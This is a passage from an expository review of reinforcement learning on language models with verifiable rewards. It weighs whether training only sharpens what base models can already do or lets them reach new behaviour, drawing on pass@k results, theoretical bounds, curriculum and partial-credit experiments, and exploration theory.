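| AceReason-Nemotron (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| Open Vision Reasoner (7 billion, visual mathematics) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

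Every model lost more problems than it gained, and gains never made up more than about 2% of what a trained model could solve. Some gains and losses would appear even without training, because a model that solves a problem once in 8,192 tries will often solve it in one set of samples and not in the next. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. It could explain Phi-4-reasoning-plus's 16 gains and 23 losses, but hardly ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses.

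Guessing is a bigger problem at this scale, because 8,192 blind guesses at an AIME answer would almost certainly include the right one. But ProRL also lost 27 programming problems and gained only 10 on one version of the benchmark LiveCodeBench. The result therefore holds up reasonably well for these models and tasks. Other researchers have also measured gains at large k, mainly in domains where the starting model was weak.

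Sharpening is also harder to distinguish from new ability on longer tasks. In the earlier example with twenty decisions, raising the success rate on each one from 50% to 90% raises the success rate on the whole task from about one in a million to 12%. The base model could already make every one of the decisions, but for practical purposes only the trained model can do the task. On the sharpening view, this kind of progress still has a limit, because a decision that the base model never gets right remains out of reach. That limit may be far above anything the base model does in a few thousand tries.

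### Why success rates fall on some prompts

The ideal policy described at the start of this section would raise the success rate on every prompt the base model can solve, so it cannot explain why pass@k falls. Two possible explanations, each from a 2026 paper, are a shortage of samples and competition between strategies.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, groups prompts by how often the base model succeeds on them. The cut-off between the last two groups is a 40% chance of at least one success in 256 rollouts, which corresponds to a success rate of about 0.2% per rollout.

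| Group | Base model's success rate |
|---|---|
| Solved | above 60% |
| Reachable | 10% to 60% |
| Boundary | about 0.2% to 10% |
| Out of reach | about 0.2% or less |

The losses should occur on the boundary prompts. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of 8 rollouts contain no success and give no direct signal about the prompt. Meanwhile, because all prompts share the same weights, updates from easier prompts keep making the model more confident on the boundary prompts too. The rare solution may disappear before training has rewarded it often enough to preserve it.

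To turn this into a theorem, Zhou assumes that each prompt has one family of correct responses and one of incorrect responses, and that by the end of training the model produces responses from only one of them. If the base model's success rate is below some threshold, that is the incorrect family. The fall in pass@k on those prompts follows almost entirely from this assumption. Zhou presents it as a simplified picture of where training ends up, and does not derive it from GRPO.

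Zhou's experiments, on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without SFT, appear to fit the account well. GRPO lowered pass@256 on boundary prompts by 39 points. Zhou then changed the training so that prompts the base model had failed in 8 trial samples were used only to keep the model close to the base model. With this change, pass@256 on boundary prompts no longer fell, and pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test set reached 73.0%, compared with 69.1% for the base model.

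But the reported numbers are inconsistent. After GRPO, the model could no longer solve an average of 654 boundary prompts that the base model could solve, yet the figure for all prompts, including boundary prompts, is only 201. The pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the base model and the first GRPO run also match Yue and colleagues' scores to the decimal on both benchmarks, even though the two papers describe different batch sizes and training lengths. Zhou does not explain the inconsistency or the matching scores. The four groups are a useful way to break down a pass@k curve, but the measurements need to be replicated independently.

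*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which training lowers pass@k even when samples are plentiful. All prompts share a fixed set of strategies, and each strategy solves each prompt with a fixed probability. The policy uses each strategy with a probability equal to its weight. Training multiplies each weight by e^(τf), where f is the strategy's average success rate over all prompts and τ measures the amount of training, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. This is the same exponential tilt as before, applied to strategies instead of responses.

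Suppose there are ten prompts and two strategies. Strategy A solves eight of the prompts half the time, strategy B solves the other two half the time, and each always fails on the other's prompts. The base model uses A 80% of the time and B 20%, so it succeeds at a rate of 0.4 on the eight prompts and 0.1 on the two. Its pass@1 is 0.34 and its pass@64 is almost 1. Strategy A has the higher average success rate, so training makes the model use it more often. Once the model uses B only 0.2% of the time, pass@1 has risen to 0.40, but pass@64 has dropped to 0.81 because the model rarely solves the two prompts that need B. The base model has the higher pass@k from k = 4 onwards.

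Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that can solve certain prompts, every update that raises pass@1 makes the model worse on at least one prompt. Being the best strategy on some prompt is not enough, because a generalist strategy that is nearly as good everywhere could then replace the others without making the model worse on any prompt. The result holds exactly when some set of positive weights on the prompts gives all strategies the same average success. In the example, counting each of B's prompts four times does this. The pass@k curves are guaranteed to cross if, in addition, the base model's hardest prompts depend only on strategies whose average success is below the base model's pass@1. If a more successful strategy can also solve a hard prompt, the model may get worse on some other prompt instead, and the curves may never cross.

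The result depends on all prompts sharing one policy. If each prompt had its own, training with exact gradients would never lower the success rate on any of them. Under the first assumption, a trainer who prevents the success rate from falling on any prompt gives up the entire gain in pass@1.

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can move a model along the trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k but cannot improve both without limit. Much of that conclusion follows from the assumption that the strategies and their success rates never change, which means training cannot make a strategy more reliable or combine two into a third. Liu trained no model, and the only empirical check uses Zhou's published curves, so the doubts about those numbers apply to it too. Still, the theorem convincingly explains why success on rare problems can fall during training that never penalises it directly.

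### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculate how many reward queries it takes to go beyond the base model, using a simplified language model. Each reward query checks a response or part of one. They start from a finding they credit to Karan and Du, that sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution can match or outperform reinforcement learning.

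The model writes a response of N tokens, choosing each from a vocabulary of V tokens. For each candidate next token, a fixed function φ turns the prompt, the text so far and the candidate into a list of numbers called features. The candidate's score is the sum of these features weighted by w, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training changes only w, which is like training the last layer of a language model and freezing the rest.

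Each prompt has exactly one correct response, and the outcome reward is 1 only if every token matches it. The main assumption, called a margin condition, is that a single weight vector of length 1 scores each correct next token at least γ higher than every alternative, provided that the text so far is correct. The feature vectors have length at most 1. A small γ means that right and wrong tokens are hard to tell apart.

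Let α be the probability that the base model gives the correct response to a prompt. For prompts with at least this α, a version of policy gradient can raise the probability of the correct response to 1 − ε on average, with a number of reward queries of about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

leaving out logarithmic factors. The 1/α is the same waiting time as before. The base model enters this analysis as the source of samples, not as the starting weights, which are zero.

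Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile, Q(ε), to extend the analysis from single prompts to an average over all prompts. It is the value of α that separates the hardest fraction ε of prompts from the rest. If the base model gives the correct response less than once in 10,000 tries on the hardest 5% of prompts, and more often on all the others, then Q(0.05) is one in 10,000. A trainer who accepts an error rate of ε can give up on roughly the hardest fraction ε of prompts, but the model must learn the rest, and the hardest of those has an α of about Q(ε). So 1/Q(ε) replaces 1/α in the formula.

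The number of queries can become very large when Q(ε) is tiny. If the base model does no better on some prompts than picking tokens uniformly at random, α is 1/V^N on those prompts, and the number of queries can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call such prompts off-support. With V = 32 tokens to choose from and a response of N = 128 tokens, V^N is about 10^192.

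A better algorithm would not always remove this barrier. For some base models and tasks, every algorithm that relies on outcome rewards provably needs about 1/(γ²Q(ε)) queries. Foster and colleagues had already proved a related lower bound in terms of coverage.

Training on more labelled examples before reinforcement learning does not avoid the problem either. In the worst case, raising Q(ε) above the level of random typing takes about 1/(γ²ε) examples, but supervised training on that many examples is enough to bring the error down to about ε. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards then either needs exponentially many samples or has little left to improve.

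### How process rewards avoid the barrier

The barrier disappears if a checker can judge each partial response. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's version, the process reward is 1 as long as every token so far is correct. The algorithm samples a complete response from the current policy and keeps it if it is right. If not, it builds a response token by token, redrawing each token until it is correct. It then trains on the result.

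The number of queries now depends on the chance of getting the next token right after a correct beginning. The token-level likelihood quantile is defined like Q(ε), but uses the lowest such chance anywhere in the response. Even a model that picks tokens uniformly at random has a 1/V chance of getting each one right, however long the response is, so the worst case takes about (N·V + 1/ε)/γ² queries instead of (V^N + 1/ε)/γ². With the numbers above, N·V is 4,096. Fewer queries are needed for the same reason as in the example with twenty decisions.

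Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compared outcome and process rewards on an artificial task with those dimensions, in which the prompts formed 32 clusters. After supervised training, the model gave the correct response with a probability below 10^-12 on 4 of the 32 clusters. They then ran 4,000 steps of policy gradient with 1,024 samples per step. None of the four clusters improved with outcome rewards, but the average likelihood of a correct response on them rose with process rewards. Roughly 4 million samples are far too few to find responses that rare, which is enough to explain why outcome rewards failed.

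On the hardest MATH500 problems, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and its base model both had an estimated success rate of zero. That fits the theory, but the estimates used only 64 samples per problem, and a model with a true success rate of one in a thousand would usually fail all 64 times.

This model differs greatly from a real one. A real task accepts many wordings, so its success rate can be far higher than the probability of any single response. Perfect process rewards are also rare, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn good ones efficiently. In a deep network, training changes the features as well as the final weights, so learning on easy prompts can help with hard ones in more ways.

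The lower bounds also describe worst cases, in which success on one prompt may help very little with another. The artificial task is close to this worst case because the model's features for one cluster barely overlap with those for the next. Problems in mathematics and programming have much more in common. If a model can learn a useful step on a problem it sometimes solves and then apply it to one it never solves, it can get past the barrier without sampling the hard solution by luck.

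## The case that training can reach behaviour never seen in the base model

According to this view, training on related tasks can raise the success rate p on an unsolved task before its first success, because the model uses the same weights for every task. If p rises far enough, a success appears within an ordinary number of rollouts, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen it directly.

The mathematics of the policy gradient allows for this. Suppose an update from related tasks moves the weights by a small step in the direction u. On an unsolved prompt, the effect is roughly

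change in log p = step size × (g · u)

where g is the average of ∇log π(y | x) over the successful responses to that prompt. The dot product g · u is positive if the step makes those responses more likely overall. The right-hand side does not contain p, so a rare behaviour can grow by the same percentage per update as a common one. If each update adds 0.01 to log p, a success rate of one in a billion reaches one in a hundred after about 1,600 updates. Waiting for a lucky first success would take about 122,000 batches of 8,192 rollouts.

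But g · u is close to zero if the tasks have little in common, as in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's artificial task, and negative if learning one makes the model worse at the other, as in Liu's model of competing strategies. The case therefore depends on experiments in which related tasks did help.

### ProRL's long run on many kinds of task

According to Wu and colleagues' summary, NVIDIA's 2025 paper on ProRL argues that sharpening appears mainly in domains where the base model is already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can expand what a model solves in other domains. ProRL's base model had already been fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek's R1. NVIDIA trained this series of models on 136,000 examples from five domains (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Up RL*). The last column of the table gives the rise in the average benchmark score, in percentage points.

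| Domain | Examples | Reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | pass or fail | 14.7 |
| Programming | 24,000 | share of tests passed | 13.9 |
| Science | 25,000 | pass or fail | 25.1 |
| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | partial credit | 54.8 |
| Following instructions | 10,000 | partial credit | 18.1 |

Training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on 32 GPUs. When scores fell or stopped improving, the researchers sometimes made the current policy the reference point for the drift penalty and restarted the optimiser. In the formula for the ideal policy, this replaces π₀ with a policy that already succeeds more often, so gains from successive runs can compound. A later version of the model reached 3,000 training steps.

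Part of the large gain on logic puzzles came from learning the answer format. The base model did badly even on simple algebra and arithmetic puzzles because it boxed its answers, as it would for a mathematics problem, instead of using the tags the prompt specified. After training, it scored highly on these puzzles but often made no meaningful progress on harder categories, including games and some pattern puzzles. *Scaling Up RL* attributes these failures to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge, and suggests that the model may need extra fine-tuning data to get started.

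Wu and colleagues retested the puzzles that the ProRL paper had singled out as hard for the base model, using up to 16,384 samples per puzzle. The base model caught up on nine kinds of puzzle. In a difficult graph-colouring task, for example, the ProRL model solved 96% of the puzzles at the first attempt and the base model 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. The ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of samples on three other kinds: a one-dimensional pattern puzzle, a planning puzzle called boxnet, and colouring graphs with 20 vertices. These three are the strongest evidence in ProRL that training expanded the range of problems the model could solve.

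The results also give some support to the idea that expansion is more common outside mathematics. Of the 48 problems that only the second version of ProRL solved, 39 were outside mathematics. But the model also lost 113 problems there, about three for each one it gained, compared with about seven in mathematics. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% to the base model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% to the base model's 40% with 1,024.

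With five domains in the training mix, it is hard to tell which examples, if any, taught the model to solve the new puzzles. Smaller experiments can better isolate the cause.

### From no correct programs to nearly all correct

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, designed a task that models could not have seen in pretraining. They started from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a small programming language for it. One type of instruction removes the colour at the front of the tape and branches on it, and another adds a colour to the end. In HAS, the family of problems they studied most closely, the program must accept the tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

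The base model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. It never wrote a fully correct program in 128 tries per problem. Over the 100 test problems, that makes 12,800 failures, which puts its average success rate below about one in 4,000 with 95% confidence. The researchers then trained it with GRPO on 742 other HAS problems, using 48 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt at each step. They compared three ways of giving the reward:

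1. With a reward only for programs that passed every test, the model made no progress.
2. With a reward equal to the share of tests passed, the score improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off. Fewer than one program in 10,000 was fully correct.
3. In the successful version, the researchers used the share of tests passed as a warm-up and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, less than 1% of programs were fully correct. The success rate then rose suddenly, and the final model solved nearly all the test problems.

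With partial credit, failed programs no longer all get the same score, so GRPO has a training signal. After the warm-up, even at a success rate of one in 10,000, the model would produce a correct program about every 13 steps.

Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise grokking, which is when a network abruptly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. The shape of the curve is weak evidence of a sudden discovery, because the toy model's learning curve looks the same. The warm-up matters more, because it made full solutions common enough for the all-or-nothing reward to work without giving the model any example solutions.

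The same pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model and with other families of problems. Reusing up to three earlier correct programs for a problem made the rise come earlier, though the model then converged more slowly. But the warm-up failed on PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family. The share of tests passed rose modestly and levelled off, and no program passed them all. Training on partial credit can stall like this because a program can pass many tests without being close to a solution. For instance, a program that rejects every tape passes every test where rejection is the right answer.

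Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the warm-up with training on related problems. The model first learned some basic Manufactoria families, then practised one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty before moving on to HAS. After practising REGEX, which asks for programs that recognise patterns in the tape, the model learned to solve nearly all the HAS problems. Its success rate stayed low after practising COMPR, which asks for programs that read the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. HAS, like REGEX, is about finding patterns, so this fits the idea that g · u depends on what the tasks have in common.

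Another of their experiments tested the model on tasks absent from training. The model had to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving containers. It trained on six basic kinds of problem, such as a moving container or added gravity, and its success rate on them jumped to about 70% around step 200. Its success rate on untrained combinations, such as a moving container with gravity, rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. It stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different idea, such as special starting conditions that make the motion repeat perfectly. So p can rise a long way on a task the model was never rewarded for, at least when the task combines parts the model has learned separately.

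### Adding easier examples

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a simpler task. The model receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, which has several branches running out from a centre, and must give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each. The base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had already had SFT, but when the researchers trained it on the hard graphs alone, no rollout earned a reward.

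They tried four algorithms on the hard graphs, three of them designed to get more out of scarce rewards:

- **Plain reinforcement learning.** They used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. With every reward at zero, the model learned nothing.
- **Credit for individual steps.** VinePPO samples several continuations before and after each step of a solution, and scores the step by how much it changes the success rate. None of the continuations succeeded, so every step scored zero.
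- **Dense rewards from another model.** Progress Rewards works in a similar way, but another model, called the prover, writes the continuations. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that solved the hard graphs about 65% and 85% of the time. Half or more of the steps then received a nonzero score, but the model still failed and often ended up repeating characters. They suspect that the provers' behaviour was too different from that of the model in training.
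- **An incentive for diversity.** Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of N attempts right. When nearly every attempt failed, the failures received very large negative weights and the output broke down. A stronger drift penalty prevented this, but the model still learned nothing.

All four algorithms worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, which the base model solved about 20% of the time. Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of several of the algorithms, so their code may contain bugs, but the results on these small graphs make that less likely.

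They then went back to plain Dr. GRPO and changed only the training data.

| Training graphs (branches × nodes per branch) | Result on the hard 10 × 10 graphs | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 only | no success | nothing |
| 10 × 10 and 2 × 5 | no success | to explore only two branches |
| 10 × 10 and 5 × 2 | no success | to look up the answer without backtracking |
| 10 × 10 and 5 × 5 | about 85% | to search the branches |
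| 10 × 10 and all three easier kinds | solved | to search the branches |
| 5 × 5 only | about 65% | to search the branches |

The last row is the most direct evidence for this view. A model trained only on the 5 × 5 graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones, although it had never received a reward on a hard graph. When training also included the hard graphs, the easier ones presumably raised p until successes appeared on the hard ones, and reinforcement learning then raised p further.

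Prakash and Buvanesh explain the transfer as the reuse of skills. On the 5 × 5 graphs, the model can learn to follow a branch to its end, go back and try the next one. The hard graphs need the same routine repeated more often. The model then searches over a few useful routines, which are far fewer than all possible sequences of tokens. The two researchers advise including every available level of difficulty, because it is hard to know in advance which one will help. That may not work everywhere, since *POPE* found that easy problems can hinder learning on hard ones.

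### When partial credit is enough

Sun and colleagues' partial credit worked, while the step scores in the graph experiments did not, because the scores came from different sources. Partial credit was the share of tests passed, which is measured directly on the failed program, so two failures can score differently even when no program is fully correct. The step scores all depended on continuations written by the model or by a prover.

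Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested sparse and dense rewards on behaviours whose starting rates they controlled. In one task, the model had to produce a particular film quote. They used SFT to make some copies of each model more likely to produce the quote and others almost certain not to, and left a third set unchanged. They then applied reinforcement learning with a sparse reward for the full quote. The table shows the unchanged models, with rates measured over 10,000 samples.

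| Model | Before training | After training with the sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The copies that had learned the quote started between 8% and 43% and finished above 92%, while the copies that had learned to avoid it stayed at zero. These results fit the waiting and learning times in the toy model, where a low starting rate matters more than model size.

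Clay and colleagues then gave Qwen3-1.7B a dense reward based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the response into the quote. Its success rate rose from about 0.5% to nearly 50%. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already had SFT, on a single AIME problem, with a judge model giving partial credit for reaching any of five parts of the correct solution. The success rate rose from 3.9% to 92.2%, whereas training with a sparse reward raised it to 10.2%.

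The paper concludes that dense rewards can teach behaviour with negligible probability in the base model, but its experiments support a weaker claim. The base model already produced the AIME answer 4% of the time, often enough for it to appear in about half of all groups of 16 rollouts, and partial credit made learning it much more effective. When the researchers first suppressed the answer in a copy of the model, to 0% in 128 samples, the copy still never gave it after training with the dense reward. Its average partial score rose to about 0.6, so it had relearned some of the steps. However, the copy had learned to avoid the answer, and may be harder to train than a model that has never found it.

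### Starting from an early checkpoint

The experiments so far all began with finished models, whose training data may have included similar tasks. Bansal and colleagues pretrained their own model and applied reinforcement learning at different points during pretraining. The checkpoint that went from about 2% to about 18% on GSM8K had been trained on only 4 billion tokens of text, with no SFT. It learned entirely from its own attempts, with a reward for the right answer and a small one for the right format.

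Some runs from this checkpoint learned little more than the format. For example, Bansal and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in their random seed and had almost identical training rewards. One improved considerably on the GSM8K test set. The other barely improved at pass@1 and got worse at pass@32, and its validation reward reached only 10%, all of it for correct formatting. By 10 billion tokens, the outcome no longer depended on the seed.

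Reinforcement learning produced expansion up to pass@32 when applied directly to a checkpoint, but sharpening when applied after SFT. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving less to discover. For checkpoints from 10 billion tokens onwards, though, reinforcement learning alone and SFT followed by reinforcement learning ended with similar pass@32 scores on GSM8K. SFT had already supplied most of the gain at large k, so whether the later reinforcement learning counts as expansion depends partly on which model is the baseline.

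The largest k in these tests was also only 32. A problem that the base model solves once in 200 tries will go unsolved in 32 samples about 85% of the time. If training raised that rate to one in 20, the result would look like expansion at k = 32. With the hundreds of samples that Yue and colleagues used, the base model would usually have solved the problem already. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can work from a weak start, but not that the solutions were missing from the base model.

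On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, direct reinforcement learning did worse than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining led to a much larger gain from reinforcement learning than making the model four times bigger did. This suggests that a model's pretraining text affects which solutions it can reach by trial and error more than its size alone does.

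### Whether more rollouts per prompt help

Bansal and colleagues also compared 5 and 64 rollouts per prompt on sets of easy and hard grade-school problems. Training with 64 rollouts needed fewer prompts, but both settings ended with about the same accuracy, and 5 rollouts generally used less computation. The base model solved each hard problem at most 8 times in 64, so it could already solve many of them some of the time.

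*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a later NVIDIA paper, found a larger effect. ProRL's mathematics scores had stopped improving after about 3,000 steps, then fell when training continued with 16 rollouts per prompt. *BroRL* continued from the 3,000-step model with 512 rollouts per prompt, and the scores rose again.

The two results are compatible if ProRL's model solved the remaining problems less often than Bansal and colleagues' model did. At a success rate of 0.5%, about 8% of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one success, compared with 92% of groups of 512. When most prompts already produce successes in small groups, extra rollouts add little.

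Liu and colleagues give another reason why large groups might help. In a simplified model of one update, they split the change in the total probability of correct tokens into three parts. The first two, from rewarding correct tokens in the sample and penalising incorrect ones, can only raise the total. The third, from tokens that were not sampled, can lower it. For a token of probability p, the size of this third effect is on average proportional to p²(1 − p)^N, where N is the number of samples. Taking more samples therefore makes an update less likely to suppress a correct token that was not sampled. This protects existing behaviour but does not create new behaviour. In their simulation, 10,000 of 128,000 tokens were correct, so correct tokens were common from the start.

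### Discovery and then sharpening in a trillion-parameter model

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model from Ant Group that had not been through supervised fine-tuning. During early training, its pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase. If so, the two views may describe different stages of the same run, and a study that compares only later checkpoints could miss the early rise in pass@1024.

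The model's size helped considerably. The model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while a smaller, 104-billion-parameter model with the same training set-up reached 71.7% after 5,200 steps. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, found that a larger model did not gain more from reinforcement learning, but their models were far smaller and they measured improvement relative to each base model.

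Pass@1024 may have risen partly because the model had learned to finish its answers in the right form and had more room to write them. Half of the maximum reward was for using the right tags and stopping properly, and the trainers doubled the response limit every 800 steps, from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Tang and colleagues describe the early gains as unlocking abilities that were dormant after pretraining. They think that pretraining sets a rigid upper limit, and that a model cannot invent mathematical concepts or proof techniques absent from its pretraining data. On their account, reinforcement learning can reach behaviour that the base model has never shown in practice, but only if pretraining supplied the concepts and techniques it requires.

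### Answer format, guidance and synthetic tasks

Learning the answer format clearly explains some of the gains in ProRL and in Bansal and colleagues' runs, but it cannot explain the graph-search result. Every mixture of graphs trained the model to answer in the same format, but only those that included the 5 × 5 graphs helped with the hard ones. Likewise, both intermediate families in Manufactoria used the same programming language, but only the one about patterns led to success on HAS. In both experiments, the model seems to have transferred a method of solving the problem.

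A more serious objection is that partial credit and easier tasks are forms of guidance, though the amount of guidance varies. Test cases check what a program does without describing how to write it. Clay and colleagues' judge gave credit for known parts of the correct solution, which reveals more. A reward based on edit distance to a target quote effectively contains the quote, and a trainer who has the quote could use it as an SFT example instead. Easier graphs contain no solution to a hard graph, but whoever chose them had to know, or find out by experiment, which ones would help.

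Despite this objection, the experiments show that a model can learn to solve a task without ever seeing a solution to it, and the theorem on process rewards supports the same conclusion. Such learning is useful when nobody can write a solution but somebody can write tests or simpler versions of the task. But the experiments do not show that an all-or-nothing reward on a single unsolved task is enough, and in Sun and colleagues' and Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments it was not.

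The tasks with the clearest results are also synthetic. Using an invented programming language makes it unlikely that the model saw the solutions in pretraining, but these tasks are unusually favourable to transfer. All the HAS problems share one general strategy, so a model that finds it can solve hundreds of them. In mathematics and programming, many hard problems each need their own idea, and there may be no easier problem that teaches it. Sun and colleagues add that, in a large mixed training set, any one hard problem comes up too rarely for the model to repeat an occasional success.

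### Whether p rises before the first success

The central disagreement is about what happens before the first success on a hard task. If reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviour more likely, the probability of success, p, starts to rise only after a lucky rollout has been rewarded. If training on related tasks can also raise p, the rise comes earlier and leads to the first success. A plot of rewards on the hard task cannot distinguish these accounts, because both predict zero reward until the first success.

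The scores on hard graphs (65%) and on untrained combinations in the bouncing-ball task show that p can rise without any reward on the task itself. Ordinary mathematics provides evidence against this. Wu and colleagues took solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 and measured their perplexity under ProRL and its base model. On AIME 2024 problems that neither ProRL nor its base model had solved, the perplexity of R1's solutions rose from 1.82 to 2.20, so training had made them less likely. On olympiad problems that only ProRL had solved, the perplexity of R1's solutions fell from 1.41 to 1.28. These measurements come from the end of training, so they cannot show whether the fall began before the first success. Perplexity is also only a rough guide to p.

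To test this directly, researchers could take tasks that the base model fails in a very large number of samples and keep them out of training. They would train one copy of the model on related tasks and another on unrelated ones, and estimate the success rate p on the held-out tasks at regular checkpoints. With 3,000 samples on each of 100 tasks, they would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success if p averaged one in 100,000. For lower rates, they could track the probability that the model assigns to a varied set of correct solutions, which they can measure without sampling one. If p rose only in the copy trained on related tasks, the rise would have to come from transfer, because neither copy could have earned a reward on the held-out tasks. If p stayed flat in both copies, a model in ordinary training would still have to find its first success on those tasks by luck.

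## The case that the search itself is at fault

Ordinary reinforcement learning explores passively. It samples from the current policy and relies on chance to produce a success, and a repeated mistake counts the same as a new one. Deliberate exploration rewards attempts that differ from earlier ones, or selects those attempts for checking. On this view, passive exploration accounts for much of the sampling needed to find a rare behaviour, and a better search would find the same behaviour in far fewer rollouts.

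### The combination lock

The distinction between undirected and directed exploration is older than language models. *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits it to Thrun (1992). Undirected exploration picks actions at random, while directed exploration uses what the learner has already seen, for example by counting its visits to each state.

The standard example is a combination lock with n steps. At each step the learner chooses between two actions. One leads to the next step and the other to a dead end, and only the last step earns a reward. Random play opens the lock about once in 2^n tries. With 20 steps that is about one try in a million, which matches the odds in an experiment from *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019). A systematic learner returns to the furthest step it has reached and tries an untried action. If that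 leads to the dead end, the other action must be right. Each step therefore takes at most one failed round, so a 20-step lock opens in 21 rounds or fewer.

Adding a little randomness to a learner's usual choices does not help much. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that the losses of such a learner can still grow exponentially with the length of the lock. They grow only polynomially if the learner is optimistic, meaning that it values an untried action as if it might bring a high reward. Directed exploration can work even when rewards are misleading. In the lock that *PC-PG* (2020) describes, every correct step carries a small penalty and a dead end carries none, so the rewards along the way favour the dead end. The paper's method keeps a collection of policies that together cover the places reached so far, and it opened locks of every length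 tested.

Text is much harder to explore than a lock. All the wrong turns in a lock end in the same kind of place, so reaching a new state means progress. In text, a wrong turn also leads to a new state, because nobody has written exactly that text before. Twenty choices between two options produce about a million different texts, most of them useless, and a learner rewarded only for novelty would not favour any of them over the others. To narrow the search, a trainer needs a measure of novelty that treats most wrong texts as alike.

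### Saving reward queries

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how much such a measure could save. They count reward queries and model samples separately. A reward query checks one response. A model sample draws one response to a prompt the learner chooses, through what they call a sampling oracle. Passive exploration checks every response it draws, so the two numbers are equal.

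Suppose the responses to a prompt fall into ten kinds, and all responses of one kind earn the same reward. Nine kinds are common and wrong, and the base model produces the tenth, which is right, once in a million samples. A passive learner draws and checks about a million responses before its first success. A learner that can recognise the kinds checks only the first response of each, so it needs at most ten checks. But if it samples from the base model, it still has to draw about a million responses to see the tenth kind.

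The general version describes each prompt and response by d fixed features, φ(x, y), much as Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu do for single tokens. The learner can use any policy that tilts the base model π₀ according to those features:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · (θ · φ(x, y)))

Training chooses θ, a list of d weights, and β again grows as the penalty for drifting weakens. If θ · φ equals the reward, this is the ideal policy from the case for sharpening. The coverage coefficient compares that ideal policy π* with the base model:

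C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over all prompts and responses

Despite its name, C is large when coverage is poor. It is roughly the number of samples the base model needs to produce a good response by chance. If the ideal policy almost always gives a response that the base model gives once in a million samples, C is about a million. It plays a similar role to 1/Q(ε) in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's analysis, but includes the hardest prompts, which 1/Q(ε) leaves out.

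Foster and colleagues credit Xie and colleagues with showing that passive exploration can need about C or e^β reward queries, whichever is smaller, where e^β applies to rewards between 0 and 1. Xie's group also designed an algorithm, XPO, that avoids this requirement. It adds an exploration bonus to the training objective, which steers the policy towards responses whose reward is still uncertain. Each reward query then provides information about θ. Since θ has only d numbers, the learner can soon predict the rewards of responses it has never queried. Leaving out constants and logarithms, XPO needs about d²/ε² reward queries to come within ε of the best possible score. With ten features and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 queries, however rarely the base model succeeds.

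### Why the model samples remain

No algorithm can save model samples in the same way on every task. Foster and colleagues prove that for some tasks a learner must either check at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw about C or e^(β/2) samples, whichever is smaller. In their construction, one hidden response earns the high reward. The learner may sample from any tilted policy, but tilting helps only if θ already points in almost exactly the right direction. With ten features, the learner could try favouring each one in turn. With enough features, at least β³ in the simplest version of the theorem, there are too many directions to try, and drawing about C samples from the base model takes less work. The construction has only one prompt, so it leaves open whether training on related tasks could help.

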